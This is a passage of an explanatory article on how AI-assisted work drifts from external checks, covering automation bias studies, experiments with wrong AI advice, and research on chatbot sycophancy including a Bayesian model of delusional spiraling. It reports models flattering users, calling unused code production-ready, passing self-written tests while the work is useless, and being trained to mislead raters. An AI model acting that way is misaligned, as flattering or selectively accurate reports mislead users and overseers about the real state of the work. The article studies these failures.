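# Feedback loops that separate AI-assisted work from external validation

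## What does it mean for AI-assisted work to lose external validation?

AI-assisted work is a program, research paper, theory or other work that a person produces with a language model. Most of it is eventually checked by a customer, a colleague, a referee or an experiment that could reveal its faults, but some of it never is. A person can build something large with a model in a few days, ask the model whether it is good, get a yes, and go on building. Programmers have described this situation in the most detail.

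An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Simon Willison's *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) defines an agent more briefly as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Given the task of adding a login page, an agent reads the existing files, writes new ones, runs them, reads the error messages and tries again. It often also runs the project's test suite, a collection of small programs that each execute a piece of the code and compare the result with an expected answer. To add the change to a shared codebase, the programmer opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that somebody must review before merging. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that this lets collaborators comment on the change and catch bugs before they reach the main version.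 In open-source projects, where anyone may read the code and propose changes, a maintainer decides what to merge.

Armin Ronacher, a longtime software maintainer, created Flask and Jinja, two basic tools for building websites in Python, and co-founded the AI software company Earendil, according to AI Engineer's conference profile, *Armin Ronacher*. In *Agent Psychosis*, published in January 2026, he described what happened after a friend got him hooked on Anthropic's model Claude. For two months he prompted it constantly and barely slept. He built many tools and felt great about quite a few of them, but then found that he did not use them or that they did not work as he had thought. He saw the same thing in others. He wrote that people who feel this productive, and who spend their time only with others who feel the same, become more convinced that it all makes sense. They can build entire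 projects "decoupled from any external validation" and run into no trouble until an outsider examines the work.

Ronacher closes the essay by calling agents "amazing and a huge productivity boost" but also "massive slop machines" for anyone who stops thinking. A month earlier, in *A Year Of Vibes*, Ronacher (2025) conceded that some people who had "completely given in to the machine" were quite successful, and that he did not know how to reason about it. The later essay is one experienced programmer's account of himself and the people who send him code. He measured nothing, but he identified a condition that can be defined.

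### Internal and external checks

An external check evaluates the work using something that its makers and their models do not control, such as users, an experiment, an independent reviewer or a proof checker (a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows). An internal check relies on something inside the loop, such as the model's own assessment or tests that the same agent wrote. Work has external validation when it has passed external checks that it could have failed. Work is decoupled when it keeps growing with only internal checks.

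External validation requires a check that the work could have failed, and that condition is hard to meet. In *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*, the programmer Christine Lemmer-Webber (2026) retells an experiment from Ka-Ping Yee's dissertation on voting-machine software. Yee and David Wagner planted three bugs in about 100 lines of code and told four expert reviewers where to look, but not how many bugs to expect. After about 20 reviewer-hours, one reviewer had found the easy and medium bugs, the other three had found only the easy one, and none had found the hard one. A colleague's approval after skimming several thousand lines is therefore a weak external check.

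"Keeps growing" also matters, because an hour-old draft has had no external check either, and nobody would worry about that. How decoupled the work is depends on how much its makers have added since it last faced an external check it could have failed. Decoupled work may be excellent, but its makers have poor grounds for thinking so.

### The loop, step by step

1. The user asks the agent for something.
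2. The agent produces an artifact: code, a document, a plan.
3. The model supplies an account of the artifact, usually a favourable one. (Models tend to agree with and praise the user whatever the merits, which researchers call sycophancy.)
4. The user is satisfied, often on the strength of the account, because reading it takes a minute and examining the artifact takes an afternoon.
5. The user asks for something larger, which builds on the artifact.

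External validation would come after the model describes the work and before the user is satisfied with it. Someone would use the work for its real purpose, or give it to a person with no stake in it.

Often nobody seeks external validation. Ronacher (2026) points out in *The Tower Keeps Rising* that before agents, a programmer who wanted to change a colleague's storage layer usually had to read the colleague's code and ask questions. The conversation was a nuisance, but it showed whether either of them still understood the system. An agent will make the change without that conversation, so the team loses the check without anyone deciding to drop it. Automation bias, the habit of following an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, makes people less likely to notice the loss.

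Feedback can also come too late. In February 2026, the open-source agent project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests. Ronacher cited this figure in *The Final Bottleneck* to show that people now write code faster than others can review it. Many pull requests in such a queue go out of date before anyone reads them, and by then the contributor may have lost interest.

Contributors can dismiss an outside verdict even when it arrives in time. Ronacher reports that when a maintainer closes a bad pull request, the contributor is sincerely baffled and asks why the maintainer is so negative. Because the model had approved the work, the contributor assumes the critic is at fault. Models can also obscure outside evidence. In a passage that Willison quoted in May 2026, Ronacher complained of bug reports full of confident machine-written guesses about causes, and asked people to send only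 what they had observed: the command they ran, what they expected, what happened, and the exact error. A failure that a user sees is an external signal, and adding pages of theory to the report makes that signal harder to use.

### A two-day plugin

*Nobody Told Me I Was Building the Wrong Thing* describes a small example of the whole loop. In June 2025 a solo consultant with decades of experience planned to spend two days writing a plugin for Obsidian, a note-taking app, that would summarise old journal entries. One AI tool turned requests into specifications, Claude Code built against them, and the consultant reviewed the results. The tests passed. But when the consultant used the word "orchestrator" as a placeholder, the task manager treated it as a specification, and the coding agent built a system for reaching consensus among several models, with fallback routing. More "engines" followed,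 including a 1,467-line recommendation engine that nobody had asked for.

Halfway through the project, the model wrote an evaluation that described the code as production-ready and included the line "you're pioneering a new way to build software". The consultant found this alarmingly pleasant to read and nearly accepted it.

After six weeks, the consultant asked what one of the files was for, and the agent pointed to an example script. The script had never run, and when the consultant tried it, it failed immediately because it assumed an environment in which the plugin cannot work. An audit of which files used which others then found that 75% of the code was dead, meaning that nothing in the program relied on it. The consultant threw the project away and started again.

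The plugin saved summaries to notes, as its author had wanted, so checking whether it worked would not have stopped the project. Asking whether anyone needed it would have, but neither the tests nor the model's evaluation covered that question. The author writes that when you ask the builder to judge the building, "you don't have a feedback loop. You have a mirror." At Yahoo!, where the author had worked from 2004 to 2007, planning meetings forced everyone to consider whether anyone needed what they were building, though the process was slow and maddening.

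This is one person's account of one project, and programmers overbuilt things long before AI. Agents have also improved since then and now routinely run what they write, so a current one would probably have caught the broken script, though it might not have stopped the consultant from building the engines. In September 2026 Ronacher, in *Astra for Coding*, described leaving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to work unattended on a version of Python with new language features. It ran for 35 hours before he switched it off, adding a net 75,000 lines in 79 commits (saved sets of changes) at a cost of about $1,200. The agents compiled and tested as they went, and their notes contain entries such as "pass all 328", but the task labels in those notes degenerated from 1, 2 and 3 to "8b2c2b3". Ronacher concluded that the run had delivered "absolutely nothing of value". He had deliberately withheld all oversight,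 and his earlier experiments of this kind had stopped sooner and left something digestible behind, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. It does show that a capable agent can keep satisfying its own tests for a long time.

Unattended loops also succeed, sometimes very well. In *The Coming Loop*, Ronacher gives two examples: translating a program from one programming language to another, which he has done himself, and searching for ways to make code faster. Both have external validation as defined above, because the loop can check a translation against the old program's output, which the agent did not write, and can measure how fast code runs. Ronacher puts more weight on whether the code has to last, and he thinks another model's opinion is often good enough to drive the next attempt. His view is closer to the one above than it seems, since code that is soon thrown away does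 not keep growing.

### Hard cases

A private script that its author uses every day is not decoupled from external validation, even if nobody else has seen it. If the script is supposed to rename photographs by date, whether they end up with the right names does not depend on the author's opinion. Daily use is an external check on a modest claim, that the script does what this one person needs, and Ronacher's abandoned tools fail even that check. It does not show whether the script is safe for strangers. Osmani (2026) makes the practical version of this point in *Agentic Code Review*, writing that a solo developer with no users and a team with a ten-year-old application "are not solving the same problem".

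A demo can also validate a limited claim. When the company Cursor had agents write a web browser in a week, the result supported the claim that agents can get that far. Ronacher was impressed by it as a demonstration but hoped that nobody would ever use it. Problems start when people make a larger claim without further checks. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the cloud company Box, sees this in fellow executives who build a prototype with a chatbot and mistake it for a product. According to Futurism, Levie responds that these executives did not have to review the code or fix it before it went into production.

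A project with thousands of GitHub stars but hardly any users is mostly unvalidated, though it looks otherwise. A star is a bookmark that anyone can add without running the program, so even though stars come from outside, they could hardly have shown that the work was bad. Praise has the same defect in the online circles Ronacher describes, where builders hype each other's creations.

Tests that an agent writes for its own code are the hardest case to classify. The computer runs them, so the agent doesn't decide whether they pass. But the agent chose what to test and what to count as correct, so if it has misunderstood the task, the tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding. The test suite is therefore an internal check, which can catch slips but is nearly useless for detecting a wrong goal. The same tests would be external if they came from a user, or from an older program whose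 behaviour the new one has to match.

### The word "psychosis"

Ronacher, in his title, and many of his colleagues borrow the medical word "psychosis". Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*, reported that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke in March 2026 of being in a "state of psychosis" about what agents make possible, and of a "claw psychosis" while connecting one to his house. He meant restless excitement. Levie uses "AI psychosis" to describe chief executives who are out of touch. The engineer Tom Dale, whom Willison (2026) quoted in February, came closer to the medical sense when he described near-manic episodes and compulsive use of agents among the engineers he knew.

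Psychosis is an inability to tell what is real, marked by hallucinations, delusions or incoherent thought, according to Lehrer's *What is 'AI Psychosis'*. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) use "AI psychosis" for cases in which delusional beliefs emerge or intensify during sustained chatbot use. They call the label provisional and say it matches no existing diagnosis. Critics object even to this use because the reports involve delusions far more than hallucinations. James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, would prefer "AI delusional disorder", according to a magazine interview excerpted on a linguists' mailing list under the heading *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*.

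The psychiatrist John Torous objects to the loose usage on practical grounds. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’* (2026), he says he expected a wave of patients but never saw it, and that people who may really have the illness are "getting drowned out" because any trouble involving AI now gets the label. Lemmer-Webber wants a separate term for the general malaise and proposes "vibe sickness", a phrase she found in a post by the programmer Glyph. Lehrer partly defends the loose sense, arguing that an unhealthy everyday reliance on AI may turn out to be the bigger problem, but he too thinks this reliance needs its own name.

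Torous has the stronger argument here, and "decoupled" also describes the work rather than the worker's mind. A delusion typically persists despite evidence against it. The consultant with the plugin had seen no such evidence until a list of unused files provided it, and then gave up the belief. In both situations, though, the person is talking to a chatbot. Olisaeloka and colleagues write that family and friends may offer a correction, while a chatbot can keep affirming and rarely applies any "reality testing".

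## Why do people stop checking what an AI gives them?

People who work with agents check the output a little less each month as it gets better, and seldom decide to stop. Willison once had a rule that he would not commit production code (code that real users depend on) unless he could explain to somebody else exactly what it did. Slightly over a year later he wrote that he no longer reviewed every line, because he knew the agent would get routine jobs right, and that he felt guilty about it. Lemmer-Webber puts the two statements side by side and compares the change to a bobsled run. Programmers start out using a model as a fancy autocomplete, then let it write code that they review, then stop reviewing, and all the way down they have less control than they think. Lemmer-Webber's explanation is that the slow part of programming has always been understanding and reviewing code, not producing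 it, so anyone who reviews everything loses most of the speed that made the agent attractive.

Usage records show a similar trend. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent Claude Code let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The difference could reflect growing carelessness or growing skill. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) note in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so perhaps they had stopped approving each step and started monitoring the work as a whole.

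In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. A command can delete data and leave no trace in the code under review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions this way more often than those who did not, possibly because heavy users hear of more problems and also face more requests. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something". Another felt that following the agent too closely defeated the purpose of having one.

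### Omission and commission errors

Psychologists studied this problem in the 1990s, as airliners became more automated. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on four years of research with Kathleen Mosier, divides the mistakes that automation bias produces into two types. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. For example, a programmer sees that the agent's tests all passed and releases a login page that anyone can bypass. A commission error is following the system's wrong recommendation without verifying it, or despite evidence against it, as when a programmer deletes a database table because the agent called it unused, without checking whether it was.

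Complacency differs from automation bias, though people often confuse them. A complacent operator monitors an automated process less closely than it needs, usually because other tasks compete for attention, whereas automation bias affects what the operator decides. An operator can be complacent for years without making an error if the machine never fails, and someone can read contrary evidence and still follow the machine. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. They found both in experts as well as novices.

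In the first experiment in Skitka's report, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a target centred while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

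Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although their instruments contradicted every one. They guessed that the aid was about 82% reliable when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith does not explain these errors. They still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the students working alone.

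Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member to help monitor made no difference, and neither did printing the word "Verify" beside every instruction or telling students during training that they must verify. Teaching them about the two types of error helped somewhat with commission errors. Those students made 2.59 out of a possible six on average, against 3.84 for students with ordinary training. It did not reduce omission errors. A likely reason is that people can doubt a wrong instruction, but nothing prompts them to look for an event that the aid never mentioned.

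### Experiments with AI that is sometimes wrong

Unlike a cockpit aid of this type, which prints short alerts, a language model gives reasons. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what people do with those reasons in three experiments with 1,372 participants. They used puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation each time.

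In the first experiment, people with a chatbot opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer 80% of the time. People with no chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with one solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender".

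The 80% figure overstates the harm the chatbot did. Many of those participants would have picked the tempting answer unaided, since people without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. The confidence of people with the chatbot did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

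These puzzles are very different from professional work, but trials with physicians point to the same conclusion. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and critically evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the physicians who received error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

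The training did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped at all. It also had no group working without AI, so some of the 14-point difference may come from the good advice that only the second group received, rather than from the first group believing bad advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by having 46 physicians in dermatology answer each question alone first. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the AI's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

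Physicians were misled much more often when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong answer. In cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the cases with persuasive citations may simply have been harder. Still, these physicians were doing what a careful person is supposed to do. They committed to an answer and then inspected the evidence, which led them away from a correct answer in 15 cases.

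Some studies report much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not change that rate but made the resulting errors larger. The gap between 7% and the dermatologists' figures comes mostly from using different denominators. Chanda and colleagues' 23 spoiled answers are only 3% of their 736 decisions. An AI that is usually right does little damage per decision, and most of that damage occurs in the minority of cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong.

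Expertise only partly protects people from accepting wrong AI suggestions. The best figures come from an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. In that study, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers fell from about 80% correct to 20%, and the most experienced from 82% to 46%. The researchers had made up the suggestions and had first shown ten correct ones to build trust, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this happens in a clinic.

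People also have trouble telling afterwards whether an AI made their answers better or worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so they noticed that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether their answers had improved.

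Forcing people to think first has worked better than telling them to be careful. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people decide before seeing an AI's recommendation, wait for it, or ask for it. People followed fewer wrong recommendations with these designs than when the recommendations only came with explanations. They also liked the most effective designs least, which may be why commercial products rarely work this way.

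### What a check costs

Skipping a check is often the right decision. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's output is correct 95% of the time, that checking it takes 10 minutes, and that repairing an error that slips through takes 2 hours. Skipping the check then loses an average of 0.05 × 120 minutes, or 6 minutes, which is less than the 10 minutes the check takes. Skipping saves time on average as long as fewer than one output in twelve is wrong, because 10 minutes is a twelfth of 2 hours. Real checks also miss some errors, which makes the case for skipping stronger. A check that catches half the errors saves an average of 3 minutes and still takes 10.

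If a task has fifty steps, each depending on the ones before, small error rates add up. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all fifty are right is 0.95^50, or about 8%.

Skipping all fifty checks would still save time if every error stayed a separate two-hour repair, since the repairs would take 300 minutes on average and the checks would take 500. But repairs take longer when later work builds on the faulty step. On average, the first error comes after 17 or 18 good steps, which leaves about 32 steps that contain it or build on it. If the programmer has to redo all of those, checking everything takes less time overall once a step takes more than about 17 minutes to redo (assuming that checks catch every error and that second attempts succeed). If each step takes an hour, skipping the checks leads to roughly 32 hours of rework, compared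 with 11 hours of checking and fixing along the way.

At each step, though, the programmer makes the same comparison as before, 6 minutes for skipping the check against 10 for doing it, so skipping looks better fifty times in a row. A missed error would waste more and more time as the run goes on, which would change the comparison, but the programmer doesn't see this happening. Agents do catch and repair many of their own errors, so a real run of fifty steps will usually do better than 8%. The errors that survive tend to be those the agent's own tests could not detect.

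Whether people correct an AI depends on the effort involved as well as the odds that it is wrong. *Bias in the Loop* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably. That extra effort was small compared with reading several thousand lines of someone else's code.

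### Kind and wicked learning environments

To judge whether checking is worth the effort, a user has to know how often the agent is wrong and how much harm a missed error would do. People mostly learn both from experience, but they learn well from it only under some conditions. The psychologist Robin Hogarth, in *Educating Intuition* (2001), called a learning environment kind if it gives prompt and accurate feedback, and wicked if the feedback is late, missing or misleading. His example of a wicked one is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and his predictions kept coming true.

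Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose hunches were remarkably good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain stable cues that predict what will happen, and the expert must have learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They also agreed that feeling confident is a poor sign that either condition holds.

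Some agent work meets both conditions. If the code does not run or a button fails to appear, the user finds out in seconds, and after a few hundred such failures has a fair idea of which requests the agent handles badly. Willison's trust in routine jobs may well be sound for this reason. But users learn only months later, or never, whether the design will survive another year of changes, whether a stranger can break in, or whether anybody wants the program. They can't count errors that nobody has noticed, so the agent seems more reliable than it is. The cues are not very stable either, because a new model comes out every few months and makes different mistakes from the last one.

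Much of the quick feedback comes from the agent's own tests and reports, and a user who learns from those is somewhat like the physician admiring his own predictions. Kahneman and Klein warned that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their job and unskilled at others without knowing where the boundary lies. A programmer crosses such a boundary by learning to trust an agent with small functions and then extending that trust to the architecture of a whole system.

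In one of their experiments, Shaw and Nave told some participants after every puzzle whether their answer was right, and paid them 20 cents plus a lottery entry for each correct answer. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so either could have caused the difference. Even with both, participants who consulted the chatbot accepted most of its wrong answers. In an ordinary project, nobody already knows the answers and can give this feedback at each step.

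### Is it like gambling?

None of this quite explains the sleepless weeks that Ronacher described. Vibe coding means generating large amounts of code with AI, often without intending that anyone will read it. As an explanation, *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (Thomas, 2026), published on the website of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, compares vibe coding to playing a slot machine.

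The comparison starts from flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for full absorption in a task. In flow, the difficulty matches the person's skill, and the person can tell how well it is going. Gambling researchers use "dark flow" for a similar absorption in which neither is true. Modern slot machines encourage it with what researchers call losses disguised as wins. For example, when a player bets 20 cents across several lines and gets 15 cents back, the machine plays its celebration sounds even though the player has lost 5 cents. Players' bodies react to these losses much as they do to actual wins.

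Thomas sees the same features in vibe coding. Watching code fill the screen feels like winning, but the bugs turn up weeks later. The user picks from the model's options and feels in charge, though a programmer working alone might never have considered them. Thomas adds that companies tune models to give answers people like, as slot machine makers tune their machines to keep people playing.

The research on slot machines does not by itself establish the same effects in programmers. For evidence about programmers, Thomas relies on Ronacher's account of his own experience and on a finding by the research organisation METR that developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Neither measures compulsion. The idea of a disguised loss has the most support, because Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident while taking advice that was wrong half the time. The two-day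 plugin that grew for six weeks, with its passing tests and flattering evaluation, also fits this idea well.

The comparison between coding agents and slot machines is weaker in other respects. A slot machine takes the player's money in the long run whatever the player does, but an agent often produces software that works, and a user who tests the software can find out whether it works and improve the odds next time. Thomas, whose company uses AI every day, calls it useful. The makers of coding agents also have a strong commercial reason to make the code work, whatever else they tune the agents for.

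Researchers would have to study agent users directly to show that agents hook people the way slot machines do. They could test, for example, whether people keep prompting after they meant to stop, or whether a near-success keeps them going longer than a clear failure does. Wu and colleagues' survey comes closest, and its findings don't much resemble gambling. Most of the developers reported a lighter workload, but many found supervising agents mentally demanding. This doesn't rule out a slot-machine effect, since people can find something tiring and still have trouble stopping.

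## How can conversation with an AI make a false belief grow?

People who no longer check an agent's work still hear about it from the model, and models tend to agree with whoever is asking. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) opens with a user who asks ChatGPT for feedback on a design and is told it is among the "most intelligent, comprehensive, and rigorous designs I've seen". One such reply does little harm, but the user may count it as evidence, come back slightly more confident, and get another like it.

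### How training makes models agreeable

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in large amounts of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, people compare pairs of replies, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people preferred. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate scoring model to predict which replies people will like and rewards the chatbot for replies that score well. Suppose people pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time. The scoring model learns to give flattering replies higher scores, and training pushes the chatbot towards flattery in every conversation, not just in 55% of them.

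*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts a 2023 study in which Sharma and colleagues examined five AI assistants for replies that matched users' views, gave way when users disputed facts, or repeated users' mistakes. They found such replies in all kinds of commercial assistants, and both people and scoring models often preferred them when they were well written. In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human feedback could make a model better at convincing people that its answers were right without improving the answers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. According to Bo and colleagues, the company blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy.

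Newer evidence suggests that preference training is only part of the cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models, using copies the developers had published from each stage of training. On a test of excessive validation in personal advice, the models scored 41–53% after pre-training and 74–84% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then changed those scores by no more than about 4 points. It raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points.

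Human approval may still influence a model before preference training, because developers choose the example answers and often generate them with older models that have already had preference training. The three models are also far smaller than the ones most people use, and may have been trained differently from the large companies' models. But a company that changes only its preference training will probably not get rid of sycophancy.

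### How often current models give way

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models in conversations where a simulated user sends five messages and presses for a particular answer. In one scenario, a user anxious about a performance review wants help justifying manipulated test data. The models gave way or flattered the user in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the 390 sycophancy scenarios, with GPT-6 Astra at 27%. About a third of the failures were severe enough to change the substance of the reply. Nearly all (94%) came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them.

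These rates do not measure how often models flatter people in ordinary use, because the researchers wanted hard scenarios. They built two versions of each scenario and kept the harder one if only that version caused a failure in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models. The models also failed least often on science and technology, and the test did not cover agents using tools.

A written instruction to prioritize accuracy reduced GPT-6 Astra's failure rate from 27% to 3% and Gemini's from 64% to 7%. But it also made the models colder, and Gemini's failure rate in separate scenarios about emotional support rose from 5.5% to 42%. Anthropic reports a milder version of this trade-off for Claude Sonnet 5, which was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but was too discouraging slightly more often. Companies can therefore reduce sycophancy considerably, though they may hesitate to sell a chatbot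 that users find cold.

### A mathematical model of the spiral

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, February 2026) examines whether a user who knows that a chatbot tends to agree will discount its praise. The paper simulates conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user, who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. She is unsure about a fact *H*, which is either 0 or 1. In the paper's example, *H* = 1 means that vaccines are safe and *H* = 0 that they are dangerous. The truth is always *H* = 1, but neither the user nor the chatbot knows that.

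Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion about *H*, which the simulation draws at random according to her current beliefs. If she is 70% confident that *H* = 0, she says so with probability 0.7.
2. The bot looks at *k* data points that bear on *H*. These are like the day's headlines, and each one favours either 0 or 1.
3. The bot reports one of them. With probability 1 − π it picks a data point at random and reports it truthfully. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it gives the report that will most strengthen her belief in the opinion she has just stated.
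4. The user updates. Her new belief in each value of *H* is proportional to her old belief in it, multiplied by the probability of hearing that report if that value were true.

When the bot flatters, a "fabricating" bot can make up a data point, while a "factual" bot must choose a true one. A "naive" user assumes that every data point the bot reports was picked at random from the true ones. An "informed" user knows how the bot works except for the value of π, which she estimates during the conversation.

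Chandra and colleagues started the user at 50% confidence and gave the bot two data points per round. A data point favours 1 with probability 3/5 if *H* = 1 and 2/5 if *H* = 0, so each is a weak clue. They ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever reached 99% confidence in the falsehood.

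### Working through the numbers

Suppose a naive user says that *H* = 0 and the bot reports a data point that agrees. She would hear this with probability 3/5 if she were right and 2/5 if she were wrong, so the odds that she is right rise by a factor of (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5. If she starts from even odds, one such reply raises her confidence to 60%, two to 69%, and three to 77%. A contradicting reply divides the odds by 1.5, which cancels one confirming reply.

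She needs odds of 99 to 1 to be 99% certain. Eleven net confirmations give odds of 1.5^11, or about 86 to 1. Twelve give about 130 to 1, or 99.2%, so a dozen agreeable replies are enough to make her practically certain, even if none is very persuasive alone.

With an honest bot, the data favour the truth, so the chance that random reports ever put her twelve net steps into error is only (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%. A flattering bot changes the odds because her opinions affect the evidence it gives her. When she is 60% confident in the falsehood, she states it 60% of the time, and the bot confirms it each time, which makes her more likely to state it again.

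| User | Bot | How often the user becomes 99% sure of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Fabricating | Rises with π, from almost never at π = 0 to half of conversations at π = 1 |
| Naive | Factual | Less often, but still rises with π, and clearly above the honest bot's rate from π = 0.1 |
| Informed | Fabricating | Far less often; above the honest bot's rate for π from 0.1 to 0.5, then falling from 0.6 |
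| Informed | Factual | Less often than for a naive user, but rises with π and clearly exceeds the honest bot's rate from π = 0.2 |

At π = 1 a fabricating bot's replies contain no information about *H*, so naive users split evenly between truth and falsehood. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made up random reports regardless of the user's opinion. It misled naive users too, but less often than the bot that agreed with them at every value of π above zero, so agreement does harm beyond that of the false statements.

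The factual bot can flatter the user because it usually has a data point that supports her. If she states the falsehood, the chance that at least one of the two data points supports it is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. A bot that honestly picked one at random would support her only 40% of the time. In AI-assisted work, an agent can flatter in the same way by truthfully reporting that all the tests passed and leaving out that nobody needs the feature. The consultant whose two-day plugin grew for six weeks had plenty of this kind of evidence.

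The informed user does much better. Suppose she knows that π is 0.5 and that the bot can fabricate. When she states the falsehood, she expects agreement with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 3/5 = 0.8 if she is right and 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/5 = 0.7 if she is wrong. Agreement therefore multiplies her odds of being right by only 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14. Disagreement can only come from an honest report, so it still counts in full, and one contradiction cancels about three confirmations.

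She still sometimes spirals because she cannot tell which replies were honest. A very sycophantic fabricating bot agrees with everything, which makes its sycophancy easier to detect, so her risk falls at high values of π. A factual bot's sycophancy is harder to detect because the bot sometimes has no supporting fact to offer and has to disagree.

The risk to an ideal reasoner who understands her source correctly is small in absolute terms, though the paper's title might suggest otherwise. A general result in probability theory limits how often she can become sure of a falsehood. If she starts from even odds, she can reach 99% confidence in the falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the values of π she thought possible. The naive user's worst case is one in two. Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,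 who wrote that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

### Adding outside evidence

The simulated user hears about *H* only from the bot. The following illustration, which is not in the paper, uses the same numbers but gives a naive user one honest data point from another source in each round. It assumes that the bot always flatters her and can fabricate data.

Let *q* be her current belief in the falsehood, and count each multiplication of the odds by 1.5 as one step towards it. She states the falsehood with probability *q*, and the bot's reply then moves her one step towards it. Otherwise she states the truth, and the reply moves her one step away. The average effect of the flattery is therefore

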